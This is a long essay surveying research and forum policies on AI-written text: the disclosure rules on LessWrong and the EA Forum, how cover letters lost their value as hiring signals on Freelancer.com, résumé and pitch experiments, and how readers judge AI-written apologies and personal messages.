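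The reassurance about transcription fits the reasoning behind the rule, because someone who dictates a whole draft has thought of the examples, put them in order and chosen most of the words. The detector score is a weaker reason, because a model that imitated Nanda well enough might also score zero. If authors may leave out the label whenever nobody can tell that a model wrote the text, Shlegeris's post might have passed as well. One critic suspected that the moderators were also being lenient because Nanda had a record of good work.

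Nanda suggested that authors could declare that they stand by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard, but had found people surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Experienced users misjudged this less often than new ones, but still too often. Authors who stand by a heavily edited text can ask the moderators to check it before publication.

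The EA Forum (2026), a similar site for effective altruists, had relied on authors to disclose AI writing and ran into the same problem. Some people added needless disclosures when they had used AI only for research or not at all, while low-effort AI-written posts began with a claim that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. In July 2026 the forum switched to labeling posts automatically based on Pangram's score, with results ranging from no label to "almost entirely AI-written".

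People who write in a second language have perhaps the best case for using a model. One such scientist said that journals reject broken English and that it makes an intelligent author sound stupid. If so, these authors' own English misrepresents them, and a model may give readers a truer picture. *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything*, a 2026 post on the same forum, does not accept this argument, but it does allow such authors to have a model translate what they wrote in their own language, preferably with a disclosure, because models seem to preserve meaning better when they translate than when they expand notes. The EA Forum's recommendations go further and let authors have a model redraft their English if they say so in a note at the top. In both cases the author has worked out the claims and can answer questions about them, and readers know from the note not to judge the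 author by the style.

Labels also put honest users at a disadvantage, because they lose the readers who skip machine text, while people who hide their use of AI keep those readers unless the detector catches them. Rule-breakers can also write faster, so their share of the forum's posts may grow. The moderators answered that the new rule permits more than the old one, because the old ban on typical AI style had in practice banned nearly all machine text. Writers who don't use AI may also worry about being flagged. In *A letter to the Editor*, a new user complained that detectors kept flagging their prose, which had been full of dashes since high school, though the best detectors now make this mistake very rarely.

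Critics also ask why upvotes are not enough, since readers can reward good posts and vote down empty ones. But people have to read a post before they can vote on it fairly, and by then an empty post has already wasted their time. The EA Forum's moderators had seen many posts that looked like good work but contained only a few bullet points' worth of ideas, padded with repetition. A LessWrong moderator had also seen some obviously machine-written posts reach about 20 points. Even well-considered votes would show only how much people valued a post, not who wrote it. Votes are therefore a reasonable filter for someone who holds the content view, but they do not address the complaint that readers have the wrong idea of the author.

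The critics are right, though, that evidence about the quality of AI prose is biased. Readers who dislike it remember the bad examples they recognised and never find out that the good ones they took for human work were AI-written. The reader who downvoted Shlegeris's post before the disclosure is a small exception, because that vote could not have been a reaction to learning about Claude's role.

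### What an author restores by endorsing a text

If an author checks a model's text carefully, changes whatever seems wrong and publicly stands by the rest, then the author has, in Moran's sense, told readers everything in the final text. A spokesman who reads out a statement that a colleague drafted is answerable for it in the same way. Endorsement therefore restores testimony in this narrow sense, as long as the author has good reasons for each claim and can give them when asked.

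Many well-meaning authors will not meet that condition. Schwitzgebel says that nodding along to a text is very different from producing one, because it is easy to let a word pass once it is on the page, even if it is only roughly right. In *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything*, an author who knows a lot about AI chip smuggling asked Claude Fable 5 for a paragraph on the subject and found problems in four of the six sentences. For instance, Claude wrote that chips are easy to smuggle partly because they are "compact", but smugglers mostly move whole servers, which are not compact, and ship them openly under a false description. The author thought that someone who knew less about the subject would probably have missed most of these problems, and such a person could have endorsed the paragraph in good faith.

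Models can also invent things that only the author could know. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026) defends co-writing and credits Claude as co-author. According to its postscript, a friend challenged the authors after reading a draft, but Stafiniak adds in brackets that Claude had jumped to conclusions and the friend had never seen the article. A less attentive author would have endorsed an event that did not happen. Stafiniak also admits keeping some of Claude's arguments because they are interesting, without being committed to them. Readers who know this can treat those arguments as suggestions, but a blanket endorsement of the essay would have been false.

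It is also easy to say that you stand by a text. A careless author gains from saying so falsely if the benefit, *b*, is greater than *pL*, where *p* is the chance that later questions will expose the author and *L* is what the author would then lose. If *b* is 1 and *p* is one in five, only an author with more than 5 to lose has a selfish reason to hold back. Nanda would not want to damage his reputation on LessWrong, while somebody who opened an account yesterday has almost nothing to lose. Nanda's reputation is a better reason to believe his endorsement than his posts' detector scores are.

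Even a careful and sincere endorsement does not restore the evidence of character that an author's own words give readers. In an example from the review of *The Exchange of Words*, you might believe that Graham is Scottish because he tells you or because you hear his accent, but only in the first case are you believing Graham. If he types his words and a computer speaks them in a Scottish voice, he can still tell you that he is Scottish, and you can still blame him if that is untrue, but the accent is no longer evidence. Like an accent, an author's wording can be evidence of something beyond what it states, such as what occurred to the author without prompting, which objections seemed worth answering and how sure the author felt. The author can't supply that evidence by approving a model's choices afterwards.

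Approval reveals a little, because authors decide what to leave in. In the earlier example, receiving a frank letter tripled the odds that its writer was honest. Suppose instead that a model writes the letter for everyone, and that 90 percent of honest people and 60 percent of dishonest people sign it unchanged. Receiving a signed letter then multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The numbers are invented, but approving a ready-made confession is surely easier than thinking of one. If Ben rereads his apology and means every word, he has told his friend that he is sorry, and the friend can hold him to it. But the friend still does not know whether Ben would have admitted the real reason for missing the wedding if the model had not written it for him.

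As Stafiniak admits, disclosing a model's help does not solve this problem. Readers who know that a text has two authors know not to trust their impression of either, but this knowledge does not give them a more accurate one.

Besides endorsing the post, Shlegeris shared his old draft, so doubtful readers could confirm that the personal statements were his, and readers curious about how he thinks could see what he had written before Claude tidied it. TsviBT similarly recommends that people who are tempted to post a model's text share their prompt instead. A dishonest author could forge either, but a real draft or prompt is in the author's own words, so readers can judge the author by it.

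## Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Shlegeris's readers could compare his post with the draft he wrote before he used Claude. But an employer who posts a small programming job online and gets thirty applications from strangers has only their letters and profiles, and reads the letters to judge the applicants.

Freelancer.com is a website where people hire strangers for one-off remote tasks, such as building a web page. The employer posts a description and a price range. Each applicant sends a short letter and a bid, the price they ask for the whole job. The site ranks applicants mostly by their past work and ratings, and the employer hires one or none. In the records Galdin and Silbert obtained from the site, more than 99.9 percent of applications came from people who had never worked for that employer.

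A letter written for a particular job could work as a signal in Spence's sense because writing it required less effort from able workers than from others. A programmer who has built several online shops quickly sees what a new one needs and can say so in three sentences. Someone who has never built one must first work out what the job description means, and may decide that a small chance of getting the job isn't worth the effort.

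In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter from the job description and their profile. Members could edit the letter or send it unchanged. Employers could not see who had used the button, or even who had access to it, so in practice the text was undetectable in the weak sense.

### Eighty-eight seconds of effort

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They divided the records into those from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

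To measure how well each letter fitted its job, they had a language model answer nine questions about it, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about the job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered things an applicant could write once and reuse, such as relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. Scores on the first five counted double, but dropped to zero if the letter was almost identical to another by the same person. They scaled the total to run from 0 to 18. A flawless letter sent to every employer could score no more than 5.1, which was about the average before ChatGPT.

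Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between an applicant's first opening the job page and sending the application. Before ChatGPT, applicants took an average of 88 seconds to read a description of about 93 words and write a letter of about 89. That is far less than Anna's evening, but the time spent was still informative. When the same worker took longer, the letter tended to score higher. Among workers who got the job, each extra point on the letter was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing with a five-star rating, after adjusting for bids and reputation. Adjusting for time spent as well reduced that link by about two-fifths. Spending twice as long on the application was associated with about a 3.5-point higher chance of a five-star rating. So the letter was useful largely because it showed that its author had put effort into it.

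Employers acted as if they knew this. A letter one standard deviation better than average raised an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was $149. Galdin and Silbert separated the two groups of questions and found that employers valued the five job-specific qualities but had no measurable preference for the other four.

By the spring and summer of 2024, letters written with the button averaged 11.9 points, more than twice the old average for all letters. Employers now valued a letter one standard deviation better only as much as a bid about $15 lower, and a letter's score no longer predicted whether the worker would finish with five stars. The later sample has only 1,659 hired workers, but that is enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. Time spent on the application still predicted success almost as well as before, so careful and careless applicants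 still differed, but employers could no longer tell them apart by their letters. Among letters written with the button, those that took longer scored lower on average.

The letters' scores varied more than before, and employers could still see which letters addressed the job. But they had stopped caring about the difference, because they could no longer learn much about the applicants from it.

This result is a problem for the argument from identical texts. Before ChatGPT, letters near the top of the scale won jobs almost four times as often as the average letter. By 2024 they did no better than the rest. The same letter, word for word, could have been strong evidence in 2021 and weak evidence in 2024, because the range of people who might have sent it had changed.

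### A simulated market without letters

These comparisons don't show whether employers hired less able workers, because the records contain no direct measure of ability. ChatGPT may also have changed how people did the work and which jobs employers posted. To isolate the effect of the letters, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT.

In the model, each applicant knows how able they are at the job and the lowest pay they would accept, but the employer knows neither. Applicants choose a bid and how much effort to put into the letter. More effort produces a better letter on average, though luck also affects its quality, and the effort is easier for more able applicants. Employers know how the quality of letters tends to vary with ability, and choose the applicant who seems the best value.

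Galdin and Silbert then inferred workers' ability from how they applied. Suppose a worker bids $150 for a job they would do for $100, and one more minute on the letter would raise their chance of getting it by one percentage point. That minute is worth 50 cents to them. If they stop after four minutes, the model implies that writing for another minute would be as unpleasant to them as losing 50 cents. A second worker who has the same 50 cents to gain from another minute but stops after one must find writing more tiresome. Galdin and Silbert assume that each further minute is more tiresome in proportion to the time already spent, so they estimate that writing is four times as tiresome for the second worker and rate that worker as less able.

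The correlation between a letter's score and its author's ability was 0.55. Ability here is the model's estimate from bids and time, and nobody tested the workers' skill. If both followed a bell curve, an above-average letter would come from an above-average worker about 69 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for guessing a personality trait from ordinary prose. The applicant's country, reputation and time of arrival accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in ability, so employers had little else to judge it by.

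The model also estimates ability separately for each application. A programmer who is more interested in one job than another will spend longer on its cover letter and so appear more able in that application. Galdin and Silbert's measure of ability therefore probably partly reflects interest in the job.

Finally, they simulated the same market without letters, so that workers competed on price and employers judged them by their visible characteristics. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often than with letters, and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The drop was largest, at 24 percent, for able workers who also need high pay. These workers can't compete by bidding low, and they had relied on the letter to justify their price.

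Employers lose little, because the average winning bid falls by 5 percent, from $108 to $103, which roughly makes up for their hiring weaker workers. Workers as a group lose 4 percent of what they gain from the market, even though none of them spends time on letters. In Spence's example, both groups of workers could be better off without the signal, but here the effort workers save is worth less than what they lose in hiring and pay.

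No one has observed a market like the simulated one, which has no letters at all. In the real market, a better letter was still worth about $15. The simulation also leaves out other ways employers might respond once letters fail. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial jobs, which would let employers see the work before committing. The 19 percent is best taken as an estimate of what able workers stand to lose if letters become worthless and nothing replaces them.

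### Workers with and without the button

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the button arrived. They used 5.8 million applications for jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language, from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by the words a letter shared with the job description, giving more weight to words rare elsewhere. This measure rewards repetition, which makes it cruder than Galdin and Silbert's. One letter written with the button restated an employer's request for a "horizontal scrolling section" almost word for word and scored 0.54, when the average had been about 0.11. Even so, before the button existed, applicants whose letters scored one standard deviation higher were 17 percent more likely to get the job.

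Only some members had access to the button, so Cui and colleagues could compare how the two groups changed. Members with access applied far more often, about 19 times in an active week against twice for the others, but before they got access the two groups' letters were similarly tailored. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Many members with access rarely used the button, and the estimated rise for letters written with it was 1.31 standard deviations. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before access began, so the comparison assumes that GPT-4's effects had levelled off by then.

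People who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from access. A worker one standard deviation better than average at tailoring gained only about half as much as the average worker. The button therefore narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers, which should make letters less informative. Access also seemed to raise callbacks, meaning private messages from an employer to an applicant, by about 5 percent. But a modest difference in how the two groups would have changed without access could explain that increase, and Cui and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

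Their main result is that, across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks was 52 percent weaker after the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, because every employer on the site was exposed to the new letters. The spread of GPT-4 may also explain part of the decline.

The link also weakened by 36 percent for letters written without the button. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of what honest writers lose. Someone who tailored their own letter that summer got about two-thirds of the credit that the same amount of tailoring had earned in the winter. But some of these applicants surely pasted the job description into GPT-4, so the loss to people who wrote every word themselves might be larger or smaller than 36 percent.

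The fall was 70 percent for letters written with the button. If employers could not tell the two kinds apart at all, the falls would probably have been more alike. Some employers may have learned to recognise the button's letters, perhaps because they came from one program and arrived in the same list.

Employers reacted within the first month, although most hire too rarely on Freelancer.com to learn from how each worker turns out, as employers do in Spence's model. Those who had hired before the launch discounted tailoring by 51 percent, but newcomers also discounted it by 29 percent. Cui and colleagues suggest that the newcomers had heard about AI writing or noticed how many polished letters they were getting. So readers can become suspicious without having been deceived themselves, and honest writers begin to lose credit almost at once.

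Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and an applicant's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the site, grew 22 percent stronger. A history of completed jobs is much harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. In Galdin and Silbert's records from before ChatGPT, 71 percent of applicants had never won a job on the site, and a good letter was one of the few ways they could stand out.

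Workers who used the button sent three-quarters of its letters within a minute of clicking. Those who had written better letters before tended to spend longer on editing. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average chance of 0.44 percent. The editing may not have caused the difference, since people probably take more care over jobs that suit them. But the difference suggests that employers could still learn something from an edited letter, even though extra time didn't raise its score on Galdin and Silbert's scale. An applicant who cuts a boast the AI wrote or adds a sensible question may improve a letter in ways that neither measure captures.

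### Why hiring and wages hardly moved

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled, the share completed, or wages. In the simulation, too, removing letters barely changes the share of jobs filled, which falls from 40.9 to 40.2 percent, a difference that would be easy to miss in a few months of real data. The simulation's large effects are on which workers get hired, and Cui and colleagues could not have detected these because they had no measure of workers' ability.

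The simulation and the real market differ more clearly on wages, which fell by 5 percent in the simulation. One reason is that the simulation removes the letters completely, while real letters kept about half their link with callbacks. Another is that Cui and colleagues followed the market for only five months after the launch. In Galdin and Silbert's longer records, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108. But bids from all applicants fell by a similar proportion, and the number of applicants per job more than doubled, so the drop can't be attributed to the letters.

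The two papers differ most on how well work histories can replace letters. Cui and colleagues think the switch to work histories may explain why employers went on filling jobs at the same rate. Galdin and Silbert's estimates are less encouraging, because reputation and the other visible characteristics are such weak signs of ability. Employers could be filling as many jobs as before with less suitable people. In Galdin and Silbert's records, the share of jobs that workers completed barely changed after ChatGPT, but that may not mean employers chose equally able workers, because ChatGPT also helps people write code. A weaker programmer using it might finish a job as reliably as a stronger one did in 2021. If so, the employer has lost little, but the stronger programmer has still lost the work.

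### Better prose and satisfied employers

The best evidence for the content view comes from an experiment on another large job site. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) contrasts two explanations of why employers prefer well-written résumés. The "signaling view" is that good writing is itself a sign of ability or care, while the "clarity view" is that it just makes it easier to see what the applicant can do. Helping poor writers should lead employers to hire people who disappoint them if the signaling view is right, but not if the clarity view is.

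In June and July 2021, 480,948 people registered to work on the site. A random half got software that underlined errors in their profiles and suggested corrections. In their first month, people with the software were 8 percent more likely than the others to get a job, and those hired earned 10 percent more per hour, apparently because the help changed which of them employers hired. Employers privately rated them just as highly as the others, hired them for at least as many hours, and were just as likely to hire them again. Employers usually expect more when they pay more, so if the software had tricked them, their disappointment should have been easy to detect.

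This is good news for the man who is sorry but writes stiffly. Many of these jobseekers were evidently better workers than their spelling suggested, so readers who judged them by their prose were mistaken. The software corrected that mistake, and the worst writers improved the most.

However, the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the content view needs. The software worked on sentences that jobseekers had already written about their own skills and experience, and it could not write a paragraph or respond to a request. Employers therefore still read the applicant's own account. People also write a profile once and show it to everybody, so it could never have shown that they had read a particular employer's job description. Employers on Freelancer.com had most valued evidence of that reading in a cover letter, not the quality of the English. In addition, only half of the new jobseekers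 had the software, and employers had no reason to change how they read profiles in general.

In 2023, Wiles and colleagues explained their results with a model in which better writing does not signal ability at all. They were more cautious in the version they later published in a journal. In its abstract, they call writing "an imperfect signal of ability" and recommend only software that corrects text without generating it.

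### Pitches written with ChatGPT

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) studied what happens when the software can also supply the content. They asked 343 people to write pitches, either for jobs in data science and consulting or for new businesses in retail and education. Each person had experience in one of the two fields but wrote for both, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing in these fields read the pitches and estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field.

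ChatGPT raised the average rating of the pitches slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and made the ratings more alike. Cowgill and colleagues report that it increased screening errors by 4 to 9 percent, but this depends on how one measures error. If an evaluator gives an experienced writer a 70 percent chance of being experienced, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. The average squared error was 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, which is not a statistically significant difference. The 4 percent is a rise in the evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9 percent comes from taking logarithms of the errors, which gives more weight to changes in small errors. ChatGPT mainly made evaluators less sure of their judgments. They were almost exactly right less often, but they were also badly wrong slightly less often.

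The evaluators had not been very good at recognizing experienced writers to begin with. Half of the pitches came from experienced people, so answering "50 percent" every time would have given an average error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error in either condition. They rated 36 percent of the experienced writers and 32 percent of the others as having more than a 60 percent chance of being experienced. This supports the content view, because readers can't lose much information from a text if they could hardly use it before.

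Cowgill and colleagues also explain why AI doesn't always make screening worse. Suppose an expert's unaided pitch is worth 4 points and a novice's 2. If ChatGPT adds half a point to the expert's and 1.5 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1. If it adds 1.5 to the expert's and half a point to the novice's, the gap grows to 3, and readers can tell the two apart more easily. Overall, ChatGPT helped novices slightly more. Among people from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, and there is some evidence that evaluators judged these people more accurately as a result. Someone who has worked in education for years but whose general English is weak may still know the English names of the field's software and methods, and so be able to guide ChatGPT.

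Unlike employers on Freelancer.com, the evaluators in this experiment knew which pitches had ChatGPT's help. On average they gave writers a 45 percent chance of being experienced, with or without ChatGPT, so they didn't take the better prose as proof of experience. But they would pay more for further evidence, such as a background check, when ChatGPT had helped: about $2 more than the $37 they offered when the writer had worked alone. So disclosure kept them from being too impressed, but it didn't restore what they could have learned about experience from unaided writing.

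The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Correcting a jobseeker's grammar makes their own account easier to read without changing what it says, whereas ChatGPT changed what the pitches were about. Pitches for education businesses, for example, mentioned specialised training less often after people used ChatGPT. For writers who knew their field but struggled with English, ChatGPT seems to have had much the same effect as the correction software.

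### College essays and the limits of a cover letter

University admissions essays are a harder case, because their readers often look for personal qualities, such as curiosity or perseverance, as well as ability. Galdin and Silbert mention earlier research in which these essays helped show how good a student was. The 2026 study *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, cited earlier for its figures on false flags, found that many applicants now use AI to write their essays and are penalized for it. Admissions staff can penalize such an essay without detecting the AI, since an essay that sounds like hundreds of others gives them little reason to prefer its author. Cui and colleagues warn that readers in this field may have less other evidence to use than employers on Freelancer.com. Grades can partly replace an essay as evidence of ability, but a seventeen-year-old applicant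 has nothing like a page of customer reviews to show perseverance.

A letter on Freelancer.com showed that its author had read the description, understood the task and wanted the job enough to spend a minute and a half on it, which is a more modest thing to learn about someone than their character. Employers had reason to care, since such people did better work, and the button made them harder to identify. Finishing a job well takes reliability as well as skill, so conscientiousness may partly explain the link between time spent on a letter and five-star ratings. But knowing the work could equally explain it, and the records can't separate the two.

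None of these studies was designed to measure honesty or motives, so they don't show whether a worker who sends a machine-written letter without reading it is also more likely to hide a fault in the finished code, or is just busy and applying for forty jobs. Galdin and Silbert expect models to be more useful where people write to inform than where they write to persuade, for instance by helping workers explain which kinds of job they want. An employer can also tolerate a good deal of uncertainty about a worker's character, because they can try the finished work, such as a scrolling section on a website, and see whether it works.

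## Love letters, apologies and dating messages

In 2026 the artist Olivia Tai put a purple box in a San Francisco park, beside a sign that read "Confession box: Everyone has an AI secret." *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) lists some of the secrets passers-by left in it. One person had asked AI for a breakup text, and another for a letter to a girlfriend's grandmother on her eightieth birthday. A third wrote that they "had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." Tai thinks people who confess to something must feel at least a little guilty about it. But she chose the word "confession" herself, so the box is poor evidence of how common such guilt is.

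*Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments on why people feel guilty about using AI to write personal messages. Hundreds of people imagined sending love letters, birthday wishes and thanks to people close to them. They felt guiltier if AI had written the message than if they had written it themselves. They felt just as guilty if a friend had secretly written it, but a card with a preprinted message caused no guilt. The guilt was weaker if the message was never delivered or was for an acquaintance.

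A friend's help troubled people no less than a machine's, so involving a machine doesn't explain the guilt. Saving effort doesn't explain it either, because the card saved effort without troubling them. Givi and colleagues conclude that the guilt comes from taking credit for someone else's words, which fits the character claim well. However, all of this guilt was imagined, and they don't say in their account how strong it was. According to ABC News, people who had used AI before felt as guilty as those who hadn't, so the guilt evidently doesn't stop everyone from using AI.

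### What an apology says about its author

An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023) calls texts such as apologies, thank-you notes and love letters "emotional writing", because certain emotions normally accompany them. It discusses a letter that Vanderbilt's administration produced with ChatGPT. Many people were upset, and the administration apologised. According to the essay, it is unclear what the administration had to apologise for, because the letter was not insincere and its wording was not objectionable.

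Much of what such a letter conveys is about its author's state of mind. Suppose a man forgets his sister's operation and types "sorry I forgot, work was mad" into a language model. The draft includes the sentence "I keep thinking of you alone in that waiting room." His sister already knows that he forgot and that the waiting room was lonely, so the only new information is that he has pictured her morning and can't put it out of his mind. If he sends the draft when he hasn't been thinking about her in this way, he tells her something false about himself.

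He might also read the sentence, picture the waiting room for the first time and feel ashamed. The sentence would then be roughly true, and using the model would have helped them both. But his sister, like Ben's friend, still wouldn't know whether he thinks about her when nothing prompts him to.

A letter can also show how much its writer values the relationship. Suppose writing one takes an evening and 3 units of effort for anyone, and keeping the friendship is worth 5 units of effort to someone who cares about it and 2 to someone who doesn't. Only the first person will write the letter, so receiving it shows that the sender cares. This is a variant of Spence's costly signal in which the effort is the same for everyone and the benefit differs. If a model reduces the effort to 0.1 units, both people will send a letter, and receiving one no longer shows whether the sender cares.

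### Recipients who suspect nothing

All this matters less if people are already suspicious of polished messages. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) reports a November 2024 experiment that tested whether they are. 647 American adults each read one email of about 230 words from a fictional person called Alex. It was a thank-you message from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback, and ChatGPT had written all four. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the email word by word, a second that Alex had copied it unchanged from a chatbot, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI, as in ordinary life. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and thoughtfulness.

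Readers who knew about the chatbot rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower than those who believed that Alex had written the email. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader who believed Alex wrote it would rate Alex higher than a random reader who knew about the chatbot about 88 percent of the time. Readers who heard nothing about AI rated Alex about as highly as those who knew that Alex had written every word. The difference was 0.07 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce.

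Readers who knew that either a person or AI could have written the email were a little more careful. On Zhu and Molnar's scale, the average rating was 0.39 for the human author, −0.94 for the chatbot user and 0.13 when readers were unsure. The unsure readers' average was about a fifth of the way from the first figure to the second, as it would be if they thought there was a 19 percent chance that AI wrote the email.

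Zhu and Molnar call this too trusting, because 46 percent of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But the 46 percent includes anyone who had used one to polish a single email, whereas Alex supposedly pasted in a whole message unchanged. People may have sent well under 19 percent of their messages that way. The readers who were told nothing are better evidence that people are too trusting. Applying the same arithmetic to the study's margin of error puts their suspicion at no more than about 6 percent, and their average rating suggests they had none.

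A second experiment seven months later had the same result. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that 654 new participants read a dating profile, a post about an internship or texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Those who were told nothing about AI assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human author. Molnar, in *Most people do not realize when a personal message …*, adds that people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than the rest.

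The frequent users of language models described earlier, who were very good at spotting machine text, knew that spotting it was their task. In Molnar's experiments, nobody had raised the question of whether a machine wrote the message. A message can therefore pass as human because its reader doesn't think to check, even if the reader could have detected the machine text. Participants in the first experiment also thought that people close to them were less likely than other Americans to have ever used a chatbot for messages (34 percent against 42 percent).

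Employers on Freelancer.com became wary within a month, but they were comparing dozens of letters for the same job, while a friend usually gets one apology at a time. People may also have grown more suspicious since the second experiment in mid-2025. Real friends may also react differently from people reading about an imaginary friend.

The experiments do not show that the favourable impression was false, because Alex is fictional and there is no fact about how grateful Alex was. The gap of 1.69 shows how much readers' opinions depend on who they think wrote the email. Measuring how often such messages misrepresent the sender would require real senders and an independent way to tell how much they cared. Galdin and Silbert had star ratings for finished jobs, but there are no similar records for friendships.

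### What readers conclude when they know

A reader who finds out that AI helped write a message might conclude that the sender is cold, or just that the message is weaker evidence of warmth than it seemed. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) set out to separate these reactions in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. Participants imagined that they and a friend, John, had organised a neighbourhood event that drew harsh criticism. John then sent them a text in which he either apologised or blamed them. Half of the texts carried a label saying that AI had helped write parts of them.

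In the first study, 119 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send such a message. Khadpe and colleagues divided the warm person's rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means that the message gives no evidence about John's warmth. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. It is generous to read ratings on a nine-point scale as probabilities, but on that reading an unlabelled apology is three times as likely to come from a warm person as from a cold one, and a labelled apology is equally likely to come from either. This report assumed the same ratios earlier for a person's own frank letter and for one that a model would write for anybody.

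In the second study, 280 people each read a message and rated John's warmth out of 7. Some of them read a message of thanks or a boast instead.

| John's message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drop is about 1.3 standard deviations for the apology and about 0.9 for thanks. The small rises for boasting and blaming could be due to chance. The results better fit the explanation that the label makes any message, kind or unkind, a weaker sign of what John is like. If people simply thought badly of anyone who uses AI, John should have seemed colder in all four cases.

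Participants who saw the label also explained why they thought John had used AI. Of the 145 reasons they gave, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, and only nine were about a lack of regard for the other person. So most people were charitable about John's motives but still gave him less credit for the apology.

Other studies found harsher reactions. For *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*, Scott Claessens and colleagues asked several thousand British people about someone who used AI for various tasks, and they judged that person most harshly when the task was personal. Collins's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* reports that people who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, less trustworthy and lazier, even if the writing was good and they were open about using AI. One of Zhu and Molnar's readers was hurt that Alex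 "didn't even take the time to thank me himself".

How much the AI did may explain part of the difference. John's label mentioned AI use in only parts of the message, whereas Alex had copied a whole one. A grateful friend might well ask for help with a sentence, but is less likely to paste in an entire thank-you note unread. A reader who learns that the sender did this has some evidence that the sender isn't grateful, and the note itself becomes weaker evidence of gratitude. The effect may not hold for all messages or all readers. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no evidence that an AI label made text messages seem worse, in a sample of mostly science and engineering students.

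Honest senders are thus judged more harshly than secretive ones. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found the same pattern in a study of 547 people who read a work email or a social media post. Participants thought it important for writers to disclose AI use, but had less trust in those who did. In private life the penalty is partly reasonable, because disclosure removes the deception but also reveals that the sender didn't take the time to write the message themselves.

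### Greeting cards, letter manuals and wedding vows

People who defend AI-written love letters often point out that nobody objects to greeting cards. But the recipient of a card knows that it took little effort and that a stranger wrote the verse. They can infer only that the sender remembered the date and chose this card over the others in the shop, and both inferences are usually correct. This is presumably why the participants in Hass's experiments felt no guilt over cards.

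Letter manuals are a harder case, because people copied their model letters and signed them as their own. The novelist Samuel Richardson published such a manual in 1741. Anyone who copied a letter from it was, like Ben, using another author's words without saying so. But a printed letter has to suit thousands of people, so it can't mention the waiting room, and a recipient who notices how general it is won't infer much about the sender from it. A language model can write an apology that fits the details of one occasion. If a manual letter did convince a recipient that the sender had come up with the words, it misled them in the same way as Ben's letter, and the long use of manuals doesn't show otherwise.

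Many couples repeat wedding vows from a prayer book, and nobody feels deceived, because everyone present knows where the words come from. When a couple agree to write their own vows, each expects to hear what the other came up with. Collins mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner's vows came from ChatGPT. They bound him as much as vows from a prayer book would have, but she had taken them as evidence of how he thought about her.

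### Feeling better for the message

A more serious defence is that a well-written message does the recipient good. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants in total, on how much of that good depends on who the recipient thinks wrote the message. In one study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. Some believed an AI was writing it and others believed another participant was, but an AI wrote every reply.

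People who believed a human wrote the reply found it more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a different model and found a difference of 0.47. The difference there was clear for sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, but not for understanding what they had been through. People apparently accept that a machine can understand their situation, but want the caring to come from a person.

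An effect of 0.34 is far smaller than the 1.69 for Alex. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person in the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person in the other group about 60 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the first figure is about the empathy in a reply and the second is about the character of a sender. The gap is plausibly due to the fact that an AI that openly offers sympathy hasn't let anybody down, whereas Alex had a machine thank a friend.

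Rubin and colleagues also found that people felt less empathy in a reply presented as human when they suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped with it. But they may have suspected AI because the reply already seemed cold. Zhao found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

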